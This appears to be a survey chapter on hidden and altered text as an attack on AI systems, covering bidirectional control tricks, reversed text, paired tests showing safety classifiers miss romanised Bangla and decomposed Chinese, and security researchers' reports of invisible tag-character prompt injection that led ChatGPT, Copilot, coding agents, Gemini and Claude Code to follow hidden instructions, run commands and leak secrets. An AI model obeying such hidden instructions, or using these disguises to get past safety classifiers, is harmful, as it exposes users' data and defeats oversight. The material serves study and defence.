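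One small example in their paper seems to be wrong. It puts the letters a, b and c inside a right-to-left isolate and shows them displayed as "c b a". Under the Unicode Consortium's rules, English letters in such an isolate get an even (left-to-right) level and keep their order, and only an override would reverse them. Isolates can still swap whole blocks of text while leaving each block readable, as another of the paper's examples correctly shows. A reviewer would probably find this harder to notice than backward letters, because two phrases in the wrong order may not look strange.

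Whether a reviewer is fooled also depends on the software used to view the code. When Boucher and Anderson tested code editors and websites in October 2021, Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the misleading order on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. So did GitHub in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Sublime Text left the characters in stored order, and IntelliJ made the controls visible. Many of the largest compilers, editors and code hosts have since added defences. Even when the display is misleading, the cursor usually jumps when someone moves through the line with the arrow keys, but few reviewers would check a long program this way.

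### From code to prompts

Boucher and Anderson propose two rules for compilers. The simpler rule bans all text-direction control characters. The more lenient one bans only those without a matching terminator in the same comment or quoted text, which prevents them from reordering code outside that comment or text.

The lenient rule wouldn't protect someone reading a prompt. In the earlier example, the override around "bank" has its terminator, but the screen still shows "knab". Ordinary prose has no boundary between code and comments for a terminator to protect, and a control can mislead a reader within a single sentence.

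It is safer to show the reviewer every control as a visible symbol, or to remove all of them from the reviewer's copy. If the text is entirely in English, the copy without controls appears in the order the model receives. In Arabic and Hebrew text, some punctuation and numbers may appear in the wrong place. Removing only some of the controls can distort the display more, since the Unicode Consortium warns that deleting a terminator may change the display of much of the text after it. The effect stops at the end of the paragraph.

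*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Some of these agents ask a person for permission before they run a command. If the approval window applies the direction controls without showing them, that person may approve a different command from the one on the screen. This is an inference from the display rules, not a measurement of how often people make the mistake. The text editor vim shows the controls as code points by default, and an approval window could do the same.

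### Whether models notice the controls

A model that reviews code has an advantage over a human reviewer because it receives the code in the order the compiler will use, probably with tokens for the control characters. We can't tell from the display rules whether the model uses this information.

devansh, in *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*, a post on a personal blog, tried this on several chatbots with a Python program of the kind Boucher and Anderson describe. On the screen, the program appears to subtract money from Alice's bank balance of 100. In stored order, it returns before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100. Grok passed the test with a partly correct explanation. ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Nemo failed.

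This evidence is thin. The post tests one program, with no ordinary version for comparison, on models their makers have since replaced. It also tests whether a chatbot can work out the result, which isn't quite the same as noticing the controls.

The failures are still interesting, because the early return is in the stored text whether or not a chat product removes the controls before the text reaches the model. The chatbots may have relied on what such a program usually does. Alexander and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested did the same with textbook problems.

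A proper test of models as code reviewers would give current models many programs with and without bidirectional control characters, and count both missed attacks and false warnings.

### What reversal does to tokens

Bidirectional controls change how text is displayed but leave the words intact for the model, whereas storing text backwards changes the words themselves. The reversed text usually produces different tokens, not the original ones in reverse order, as when "bank" becomes "knab".

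ByT5 is an exception for English text, because reversing a word only reverses the order of its tokens. This doesn't make the word easy for ByT5 to process, since it was also trained on text written forwards.

To read reversed text, a model has to work out which letters each token contains and then reverse their order. It may have learned some common reversed words from puzzles and programming exercises, but it can't rely on those words to read a whole paragraph.

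### Experiments on reversing and comparing strings

Few experiments outside research on defeating safeguards test reversal directly. The clearest is in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which compares two 816-million-parameter language models, one with information about each token's letters built into its embeddings. This information helped the model count letters and find the letter at a given position. But when asked to write 100 words backwards, both models got every one wrong. They usually wrote the word forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw".

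None of the 100 answers was correct, which puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true success rate at about 3 per cent. The result shows that a small model can have access to a word's letters and still be unable to reverse them. It is weak evidence about much larger models, and understanding a reversed word is a different task from writing one.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on several tasks with letters. One task was to recognise palindromes, words that are the same forwards and backwards. This requires a model to compare a word with its reverse, but not to write the reverse out. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B gave the right answer for 95.2 per cent of the words without thinking mode and 88.6 per cent with it, so thinking more than doubled its error rate. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made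 almost no difference on the easier tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-32B did better with it on several tasks.

The answers are yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time, which makes these scores less impressive. Half the test strings were English words, and a model may have memorized that "level" is a palindrome rather than worked it out from the letters.

Larni and colleagues also found that tokens cover 3.2 characters on average in English words but only 1.9 in random strings of the same length. The models often counted letters more accurately in the random strings. Reversed English probably falls between the two, and its shorter tokens may make individual letters easier to identify, even though the words are harder to recognise.

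### Longer strings

Several experiments suggest that text gets harder to reverse as it gets longer, though none measures this directly. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that models became less accurate at changing individual letters as strings got longer. In *CharBench* (2025), finding a letter's position was much harder than counting letters, and reversal depends on positions. GPT-4o, now an old model, had the best average score across the tasks, 70.7 per cent.

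*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests newer models on copying a string in its original order, which should be easier than reversing it. The strings contained only two different tokens, such as "a" and "b". They were between 128 and 4,094 tokens long, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer.

A model that loses its place while copying will probably also lose it while reversing. But strings made from only two different letters are unusually hard, because long stretches look alike. The same paper found that accuracy fell further as a string contained more repeated sections. Ordinary sentences have less repetition, and a model can use their meaning to correct a mistake.

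Frontier models generally solved the rearranged mathematics problems of Golikov and colleagues, which came with instructions for undoing the changes. This is the closest result on how those models read disordered text. Without such instructions, a model first has to recognise how the text was changed. A strong current model could probably do so for a short reversed sentence, but the experiments on smaller models and other tasks don't establish how reliably.

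### Finding reversed text

An English sentence stored in reverse passes every script, look-alike and invisible-character check because, like the single word "knab", it has the same characters as the original. Comparing bidirectional skeletons doesn't help either, because this compares strings as they appear on screen, and the sentence appears reversed. These failures follow from how the checks are defined, so better character data would not fix them.

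The table compares the cases for someone who scans a prompt for bidirectional controls.

| Text | Order the person reads | Order the model receives | Control scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew sentence without controls | correct | correct | passes |
| Formula with a Hebrew variable name | may be misleading | correct | passes |
| English sentence in an override | backwards | correct | flags |
| English sentence in reverse storage order | backwards | backwards | passes |

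A program can detect reversed text by checking whether it resembles a known language. Reversal doesn't change how often each letter appears, so the program has to look at sequences of letters. English words often begin with "th", for instance, but almost never with "ht". Such statistical detectors can also flag product codes, abbreviations or text in a language they don't cover.

Another method is to have a program reverse a copy of the text and check whether it reads better than the original. This takes very little computing and doesn't depend on a language model's ability to reverse letters. The program should try reversing the whole text and reversing each word separately, because these give different results. Single words are often ambiguous ("stop" reversed is "pots"), but the surrounding words in a sentence usually show which was intended.

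The program should reverse the copy before it applies any Unicode normalisation. If the original text stored an accent as a separate character after its letter, reversal puts the accent after a different letter. NFC normalisation may then join the two, and a second reversal would not restore the original word.

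## Paired tests of safety classifiers

A paired test gives a safety classifier the same request in two written forms, such as ordinary and romanised text. The correct label is the same for both, so a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the way the text is written. Without pairing, a classifier that misses more romanised prompts than ordinary ones may handle romanised text poorly, or the romanised prompts may have been harder to judge.

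The classifiers in these tests are either general language models prompted to act as moderators or guard models trained specifically to label prompts or outputs.

### What the comparison measures

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels acceptable, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful (false alarms). The net change in each rate is the rate for the altered form minus the rate for the ordinary form.

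The net change in the miss rate can hide how many individual verdicts changed. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts in ordinary writing and 70 of the same 100 in an altered form. It may have missed 10 that it caught before and caught no new ones, or missed 25 and caught 15 new ones. The miss rate rises by 10 points either way, but someone whose prompt has just been blocked has a 10 in 80 chance of getting it through by altering it this way in the first case, and a 25 in 80 chance in the second. The net change therefore matters most for ordinary traffic, while the share of caught prompts that are missed once altered matters most for deliberate attacks.

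Pairing works only if the altered text keeps the original meaning, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds. A model may also classify identical text differently from one run to the next, which adds to both the losses and the gains.

### Chinese characters taken apart

Many Chinese characters are made up of simpler characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). *SinoGlyphBench* uses this structure to alter text in two ways. Decomposition writes the parts separately, as 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces one or more parts with look-alikes from elsewhere in Unicode, here the Japanese Katakana letters カ and ロ. Unicode's mixed-script test would flag neither version of this word in a Chinese sentence, because Chinese characters and Katakana together count as Japanese.

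The benchmark has 980 texts from three existing collections of Chinese posts, each with one of four labels. "Hostile" (attacks on a group) and "abusive" (other attacks) count as harmful, while "benign" and "context-dependent" (too unclear to judge) do not. The researchers marked the words that decide each text's label, such as an insult, as "anchors". They then altered only the anchors, only the rest of the text, or both.

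The test used twelve general models as moderators, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no dedicated guard models. Each model had to transcribe the text, write down the intended message and explain its meaning before choosing a label. A classifier that outputs only a label doesn't reconstruct the message in these steps, so its performance could drop by a different amount.

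Over 176,916 comparisons, accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 percentage points. The miss rate rose by 6.1 points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. Because both kinds of error increased, adjusting the models' strictness would not solve the problem. A stricter model would miss less but raise still more false alarms.

Individual verdicts changed much more than these averages suggest. The models lost 24.3 per cent of the verdicts they had got right on the unaltered text. The results for each label imply that overall accuracy fell from about 50 to 45 per cent, so the models lost about 12 percentage points and gained about 7 on texts they had previously got wrong. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, although the researchers used the least random setting wherever a model allowed it.

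Accuracy on benign texts fell by 11.1 points, but false alarms account for only 5.6 of these. Almost all the rest must have come from benign texts that moved to the uncertain label, "context-dependent". The benchmark counts a harmful text with that label as a miss, though a real platform might send an unclear post to a human moderator.

| Altered part of the text | Loss of accuracy, points | Correct verdicts kept |
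|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Everything except the anchors | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the anchors lowered accuracy about twice as much as altering the rest, and adjusting for the number of changed characters hardly reduced the difference. False alarms rose by about 5 points in both cases. Altering everything raised the miss rate by 12.5 points, twice the overall average.

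The low accuracy on unaltered text (50 per cent) partly reflects debatable labels. Two people labelled all 980 texts independently and agreed only weakly before they settled their differences (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). Pairing removes much of this problem because both versions of a text carry the same label.

To check that people could still read the altered characters, two annotators viewed 572 altered forms without context and identified 99 per cent of them. The percentages for the two kinds of alteration imply that only about 30 of these forms used other scripts, so the check provides much more evidence about decomposition. However, when annotators preferred one style, they chose the cross-script version in 88 per cent of cases.

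### Warnings, examples and pictures

The researchers tried several fixes that need no retraining. One was a prompt that warned the model the text might be deliberately disguised and listed possible disguises. The next table shows, for eight of the twelve models, the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct when both the anchors and the rest were altered. The results come from a balanced subset of 157 texts. Each model had judged about a hundred of these correctly, so differences of a few points mean little.

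| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script | Cross-script, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% |

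The warning helped GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Intern-S1-Pro by 10 points or more. But averaged over all twelve models and all three ways of placing the alterations, it helped by only 1.4 points for cross-script text and 1.0 for decomposed text. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept over 90 per cent of its correct verdicts without any warning, so current models can do this task, but most of those tested did much worse.

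Adding worked examples of altered characters helped less than the general warning in the two Intern-family models, the only models tested with examples. On fully altered cross-script text, the share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from 54.8 per cent to 60.0 per cent with the examples and to 63.0 per cent with the warning.

Showing the model a picture of the text helped with cross-script text but hurt with decomposed text. In the published results, the ten models that accept images kept an average of 76 per cent of their correct verdicts when given cross-script text and 81 per cent when given pictures of it. For decomposed text, pictures lowered the average from 83 to 78 per cent. A picture shows the resemblance between カ and 力, which their code points do not reflect, but the model then has to recognise the characters by sight and can make new mistakes. Changing the font in the picture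 helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The models' written transcriptions suggest where they went wrong. In about 25 per cent of responses to altered text, the transcription differed noticeably from the input. In another 12 per cent, the transcription was adequate but the model did not recover the intended message. In 33 per cent, the model recovered the message well enough but still gave the wrong label. Altered characters probably caused fewer of the errors in this last group than it seems, because the models also disagreed with half the labels on unaltered text.

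### One prompt in three forms of Bangla

Bangla has about 250 million speakers, who write it in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) collected 10,245 prompts from six sources and produced each one in all three forms. They labelled the prompts safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The last two labels are for requests for dangerous help, with "severe" for the more dangerous ones. The test set has 2,049 prompts.

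A translation model wrote the romanised versions, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed versions, a program translated the whole prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the translated words with the Bangla ones, and replaced a random selection of the Bangla words, 40 per cent on average, with their translations. It kept the Bangla word order.

Kabir and colleagues tested six general language models, including Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Bangla model TigerLLM. They also tested three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard (17 languages) and IndicGuard (ten languages of India and its neighbours). The table also includes BanglaShield, a classifier the researchers trained on their own data. "Missed" is the share of offensive, harmful and severe prompts that a classifier passed as safe.

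| Classifier | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanised | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, mean | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | not reported | not reported |

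Romanisation roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, while code-mixing added only 2 or 3 percentage points. Among the language models, romanisation had the least effect on Gemma 4, whose miss rate rose from 47.4 to 49.1 per cent, and the most on Cohere's Command A+, whose miss rate rose from 49.2 to 87.8 per cent.

Llama Guard 3 was the only one of the three guard models to miss fewer harmful prompts in romanised text than in Bangla script, but it also raised more false alarms, flagging a fifth of the harmless romanised prompts, which are mostly product complaints. Counting only its misses would make it appear to have improved. On romanised text, IndicGuard missed more harmful prompts but raised fewer false alarms, and PolyGuard did worse on both measures.

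The high miss rates in Bangla script call for some caution because the labels and the models may define unsafe prompts differently. Kabir and colleagues derived the labels from the categories of the source collections and did not relabel individual prompts. They gave the language models the names of the four labels without definitions, and each guard model follows its own policy, which may allow a rude question that the label marks as unsafe. The effect of romanisation does not depend on such borderline cases, since it also appears in severe prompts, such as requests for help with violent crime, where there is less room for disagreement. PolyGuard missed 16 per cent of these in Bangla script and 45 per cent in romanised text, while IndicGuard missed 16 and 52 per cent.

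### When the main model also struggles

Kabir and colleagues also collected the six language models' answers to the unsafe prompts, so their data cover both the classifier and the models on the same text. The next table gives the share of harmful and severe prompts that a model complied with, first with no filter and then with PolyGuard blocking whatever it flags.

| Main model | No filter, Bangla script | No filter, romanised | PolyGuard, Bangla script | PolyGuard, romanised |
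|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 11.5% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| All six, mean | 35.8% | 34.0% | 19.6% | 22.5% |

PolyGuard missed nearly twice as many unsafe prompts in romanised text, yet average compliance with the filter in place rose by only 3 points. The effect varied by model. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied less often with romanised requests. They also gave far fewer useful answers to the merely offensive prompts, which suggests that they didn't understand the romanised text. GPT-4.1 mini could still read the requests and refused them less often, so its compliance with the filter in place rose by 12 points. The classifier's weakness on romanised text therefore matters most for models that read such text well, and newer models are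 likely to read it better.

The evidence on whether answers complied is weaker. Two language models judged compliance but agreed on only 48 per cent of the answers, and a third model decided the disputed cases.

Letting each model screen its own input reduced average compliance by only about 5 points in each form. For this test, the researchers counted a prompt as refused if the model had classified it as harmful or severe. PolyGuard and IndicGuard reduced compliance more, but in Bangla script they also blocked over 60 per cent of the offensive prompts, which the models should have answered under the study's rules.

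### Limits of artificial code-mixing

In *BanglaShield*, code-mixing raised the average miss rate of six language models by only about 2 points across the whole test set. The paper's opening example, a request for help disposing of a corpse, is far from typical. All six models flagged it in Bangla script, but five classified the code-mixed version as safe.

Even the small average effect may not be due to code-mixing as people practise it. Bilingual speakers switch languages at particular places in a sentence and keep it grammatical, whereas the program replaced words at random. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text can be ungrammatical and that nobody checked it by hand, but they maintain that the changes preserve the meaning and the label.

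One of their printed examples suggests otherwise. The Bangla prompt asks how to discourage cancer patients from having treatment. In the code-mixed version, the program replaced the word for "discourage" with *upchar*, the Hindi word for "treatment". The harmful part of the request is gone, but the label is still "harmful", so a classifier that correctly passes this version is scored as missing a harmful prompt. In another example, the program replaced the word for "help" with the English word "for". Nobody has counted such errors. If they are common, they could account for some or all of the 2-point effect.

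The romanised versions keep every word in its place, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way. But their spelling reflects the patterns of a single translation model, while real users spell romanised Bangla in many ways. Romanisation also obscures some distinctions in the Bangla script, such as those between three letters that are all written *s*. More varied spelling would probably make real romanised prompts harder to classify, although the classifiers' training data may also contain more of it.

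### Training on several written forms

BanglaShield is a small classifier with 237 million parameters. Kabir and colleagues built it from MuRIL, a Google language model trained on Indian-language texts paired with their translations and romanised versions. They trained BanglaShield on all three forms of 7,172 prompts, and trained three other versions on one form each for comparison.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, where 100 is perfect. A label's F1 combines precision with the share of that label's items the classifier finds, and is high only if both are high.

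| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script transferred fairly well to code-mixed text, which keeps most of the Bangla words. It hardly transferred to romanised text, even though MuRIL's earlier training had included some. Training on all three forms gave the best score on each. This tripled the number of training examples, but they were all versions of the same 7,172 prompts, and more examples of a single form would be very unlikely to teach the classifier another script. The benefit of training on all three forms is the study's most useful result for defenders whose users write one language in two scripts.

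The best language model scored between 41.6 and 43.9 on the three forms, about half as much as BanglaShield, but the comparison favored BanglaShield. It was trained on data from the same six sources as the test prompts, with labels that follow mechanically from those sources' categories. The other systems had to classify the prompts without training on this study's labels.

The harmless prompts also make the task easier. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 are product reviews that a program turned into customer questions using a handful of templates. A classifier can recognise these from the template wording alone, and BanglaShield labelled every one correctly in all three forms. Its miss rate of 1 per cent or less is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real traffic, where harmless questions about medicines, crime or politics can resemble harmful ones. The same translation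 model also romanised both the training and test prompts, so BanglaShield was not tested on unfamiliar spelling.

These problems affect the comparison between training forms much less, because all four versions had the same sources, labels and templates. Each version had only one training run, but gaps of 40 points are too large to be due to chance.

### Code-mixed prompts written by people

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where 524 participants tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The participants wrote about 20,500 different prompts in whatever languages they liked, and many mixed English with words from Hausa, Hindi and other languages.

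The researchers then reversed the usual procedure by starting with code-mixed prompts as originally written and using Google Translate to put the non-English parts into English. They ran both versions of each prompt through ShieldGemma, Google's guard model for harmful prompts, and Perspective API, an older service that scores text for toxicity.

| Verdicts on the two versions | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
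|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only as written | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma rated 2.13 per cent of the prompts unsafe in English but safe in their original code-mixed form. It flagged only 5.46 per cent in English, so it passed the code-mixed versions of 39 per cent of those. The corresponding share for Perspective API is 25 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would catch their English equivalents.

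That is true of individual prompts, but the third row of the table weakens the general conclusion. Many other prompts were flagged only as written, so the overall share flagged fell slightly, from 5.46 to 4.90 per cent for ShieldGemma and from 20.93 to 20.63 per cent for Perspective API. Code-mixing made the verdicts less consistent but did not make either classifier much more lenient.

The study also has no independent labels for harmfulness, so it can't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right. In one example, a prompt about serving raw pork in a *masjid* passes but is flagged when *masjid* is replaced with "mosque". In another, "a man holding *igiya*" is flagged and "a man holding rope" is not. The second looks like a false alarm caused by an unfamiliar word. Some verdicts could also have changed because the scores were close to the 0.5 cut-off, where a small difference in wording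 is enough.

### Why 2.13 per cent looks so small

Different denominators explain much of the gap between the 2.13 per cent in *Going PLACES* and the larger effects in the other tests, where *SinoGlyphBench* lost 24.3 per cent of correct verdicts and miss rates doubled for romanised Bangla. The 2.13 per cent is a share of all prompts, most of which contained nothing for a text classifier to detect, because the organisers had steered participants towards harmless-sounding prompts that produce harmful pictures. The 24.3 per cent is a share of correct verdicts, so its nearest equivalent in ShieldGemma's results is the 39 per cent.

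The table below gives the share of prompts each classifier flagged in the two forms. For Kabir and colleagues this is a share of unsafe prompts, and for Rastogi and colleagues a share of all prompts, so only the net changes in the last column are comparable between the two studies.

| Classifier and change of form | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, English to code-mixed | 5.5% | 4.9% | −10% |
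| Perspective API, English to code-mixed | 20.9% | 20.6% | −1% |
| PolyGuard, Bangla script to code-mixed | 67.3% | 64.8% | −4% |
| IndicGuard, Bangla script to code-mixed | 69.7% | 67.7% | −3% |
| PolyGuard, Bangla script to romanised | 67.3% | 39.6% | −41% |
| IndicGuard, Bangla script to romanised | 69.7% | 37.1% | −47% |

On this measure, human and artificial code-mixing both have small effects, while romanisation has a larger one. The most likely reason is that romanisation changes every word, whereas a code-mixed prompt keeps many words in a form the classifier can recognise, often including those that show the harm. The results for Chinese fit this explanation, because altering the whole text did far more damage than altering part of it.

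A classifier's results probably also depend on how much of its training data was in the second form. The comparison of training forms suggests that a guard model trained on Bangla script may have had very little romanised Bangla in its training data. The two studies of code-mixing use different languages, classifiers and labels, so a proper test would give the same guard models human-written prompts in every form.

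### Detectors of machine-written text

Altered characters also affect classifiers that detect things other than harm. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors meant to distinguish language-model text from human text in eight languages, including English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. One part of the test inserted, replaced or deleted characters in the texts, or inserted zero-width characters.

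Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others calculate statistics, such as how predictable each word is to a language model, and apply a threshold. The scores are again macro-F1, here averaged over the human and machine classes. With equal numbers of texts in each class, a detector that gave every text the same label would score about 33.

| Detector | Type | Ordinary test text | Altered characters |
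|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | trained classifier | 99.96 | 98.26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | trained classifier | 99.95 | 97.92 |
| Binoculars | statistical | 75.87 | 45.62 |
| GECScore | statistical | 83.22 | 31.02 |
| Log-likelihood | statistical | 66.89 | 26.84 |

The two trained classifiers' scores barely dropped, while the statistical detectors' scores fell close to or below the score for always giving the same answer. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, and a few damaged words make it look less so. This probably explains the drop for log-likelihood, which measures predictability directly.

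Paraphrasing the texts lowered the trained mDeBERTa classifier's score to 73.43, much further than altered characters did. Wu and colleagues' scores for altered characters combine the four kinds of character change, so the effect of invisible characters can't be separated from that of visible errors.

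## Reports from deployed products

In a finished product, the model is surrounded by software that collects text from emails, calendars and files, may remove some characters from it, and may act on the model's output by opening web pages or running commands. Experiments on models alone leave out most of this software. Evidence about its effects comes mainly from security researchers who tested hidden text on a product and published the results.

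Nearly all these reports concern tag characters. This set of invisible characters has a counterpart for every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard, so it can encode whole sentences. Researchers call hiding text this way "ASCII smuggling".

### ChatGPT, January 2024

The researcher Riley Goodside posted the first well-known demonstration of instructions hidden in tag characters on Twitter on 11 January 2024. The date comes from Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company whose article Cisco now hosts. Anyone who pasted Goodside's text into ChatGPT saw only harmless words, but the model also received the hidden instruction. ChatGPT followed it and had OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, make a picture, according to *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. Another Twitter user soon found that the trick also worked on Grok. Johann Rehberger, the security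 researcher who writes Embrace The Red, made most of the later reports.

An unwanted picture does little harm, but people who copy prompts from public collections could paste in instructions they can't see. In March 2024, Robust Intelligence found "little evidence" that anyone except researchers had used the method.

According to Rehberger's later posts, OpenAI now removes tag characters before they reach its models. This is consistent with the filter that Aiersilan and colleagues inferred from their tests of GPT-5.

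### Microsoft Copilot, 2024

Rehberger next targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, he describes how an attacker could use an email to steal the contents of other emails.

1. The user asks Copilot about the attacker's email, which contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Copilot follows them and searches the user's other emails without asking.
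3. Copilot writes what it finds in invisible characters inside a web link.
4. The user sees an ordinary link and clicks it, which sends the hidden text to the attacker's server.

In his demonstrations, the stolen data included sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service. The invisible characters mattered mainly in Copilot's output. The instructions in the email were almost all visible, so the case is weak evidence that Copilot would have followed hidden ones. The attack also required the user to click.

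Rehberger reported to Microsoft on 17 January 2024 that Copilot could handle tag characters. Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day, but opened an internal case in February after he had demonstrated the whole attack chain. By 2 July, his demonstration no longer worked, apparently because Copilot had stopped displaying links. Microsoft did not answer his request for details of the fix.

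Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 24 August and published his post on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, so most people first heard of the attack weeks after the demonstrated path had been closed.

The OECD keeps a public list of AI incidents with machine-written explanations. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls this a "realized" attack, although Rehberger's report describes his own demonstrations and names no victims. Anyone who counts such entries as attacks will overcount them.

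### Coding agents, summer 2025

In August 2025, Rehberger published a series on flaws in AI products, including four coding agents that followed instructions written in tag characters. These agents can edit files and run commands, so a hidden instruction can do more than change an answer.

Google's agent Jules works on GitHub issues, which are written requests for changes to a program. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an issue containing a visible request for a comment in the code and a hidden request for an extra function. Jules added both, then compiled and ran the program. Its written plan showed the extra steps, but Jules approved the plan automatically, so only a person reading along could have stopped it.

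Amazon Q Developer, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, followed instructions hidden in a file that looked harmless. Combined with another flaw, this let an attacker run any command on the user's computer. But Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says that hidden instructions worked less reliably than visible ones, because the latest Claude models sometimes refused them. Adding a short visible hint before the hidden text made the attack more likely to work.

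He did the same with Sourcegraph's agent Amp, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. The hidden text made the agent find a secret key on the user's computer and send it to an outside server.

The fourth agent, Windsurf Cascade, lets users choose between models, and its vulnerability depended on that choice. According to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed instructions in a file that appeared empty and called a web tool. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to detect the hidden characters but could not interpret them. Rehberger expects SWE-1's successors to learn to read hidden text as they improve. This is plausible, because Gemini followed such text much more often from version 2.5 on.

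### Gemini and other assistants, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the security company FireTail reported that hidden text in a calendar invitation could mislead Gemini, which reads a user's calendar in Google Workspace. FireTail's researcher Viktor Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes the tests in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*. In one test, the invited person saw an event called "Meeting", but Gemini presented it as "Meeting. It is optional." In others, hidden text replaced the description, the link and the organiser's name. The attack worked even if the person had not accepted the invitation, because Gemini could read it as soon as it arrived.

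FireTail also tried tag characters on other assistants. Cyber Security News reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude "appear to scrub" the characters. This is doubtful for Claude, because Rehberger had shown that agents built on it received and followed such text. A model that ignores hidden text looks the same from outside as one that never receives it. Alternatively, Anthropic may filter its chat product but not its API.

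In *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), FireTail repeated the exercise with variation selectors attached to an emoji. Gemini detected unusual characters but could not decode them until the visible prompt included the method. It then followed the hidden instruction. The table combines both sets of results.

| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Variation selectors, January 2026 |
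|---|---|---|
| Gemini | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Grok | vulnerable | vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| ChatGPT | not vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| Claude | not vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| Copilot | not vulnerable | not listed |
| Meta's assistant | not listed | not vulnerable |

Tag characters are probably easier for models to decode because each one has a fixed ASCII counterpart, which a model can learn from its training text. Variation selectors have no such counterpart, so FireTail's hidden messages depended on a code that had to be explained to Gemini. An attacker who controls only an emoji in someone else's document would also have to get this explanation to the model, and it would be visible unless hidden some other way.

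### Agent skills, February 2026

A skill is a file of instructions that gives an AI agent a new ability, such as checking code for security problems. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and agents from several companies now use it. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added an invisible instruction to a genuine skill from OpenAI's collection. Someone reviewing the file on screen would see only the original text. When he used the skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it printed his test phrase and ran a script from his website.

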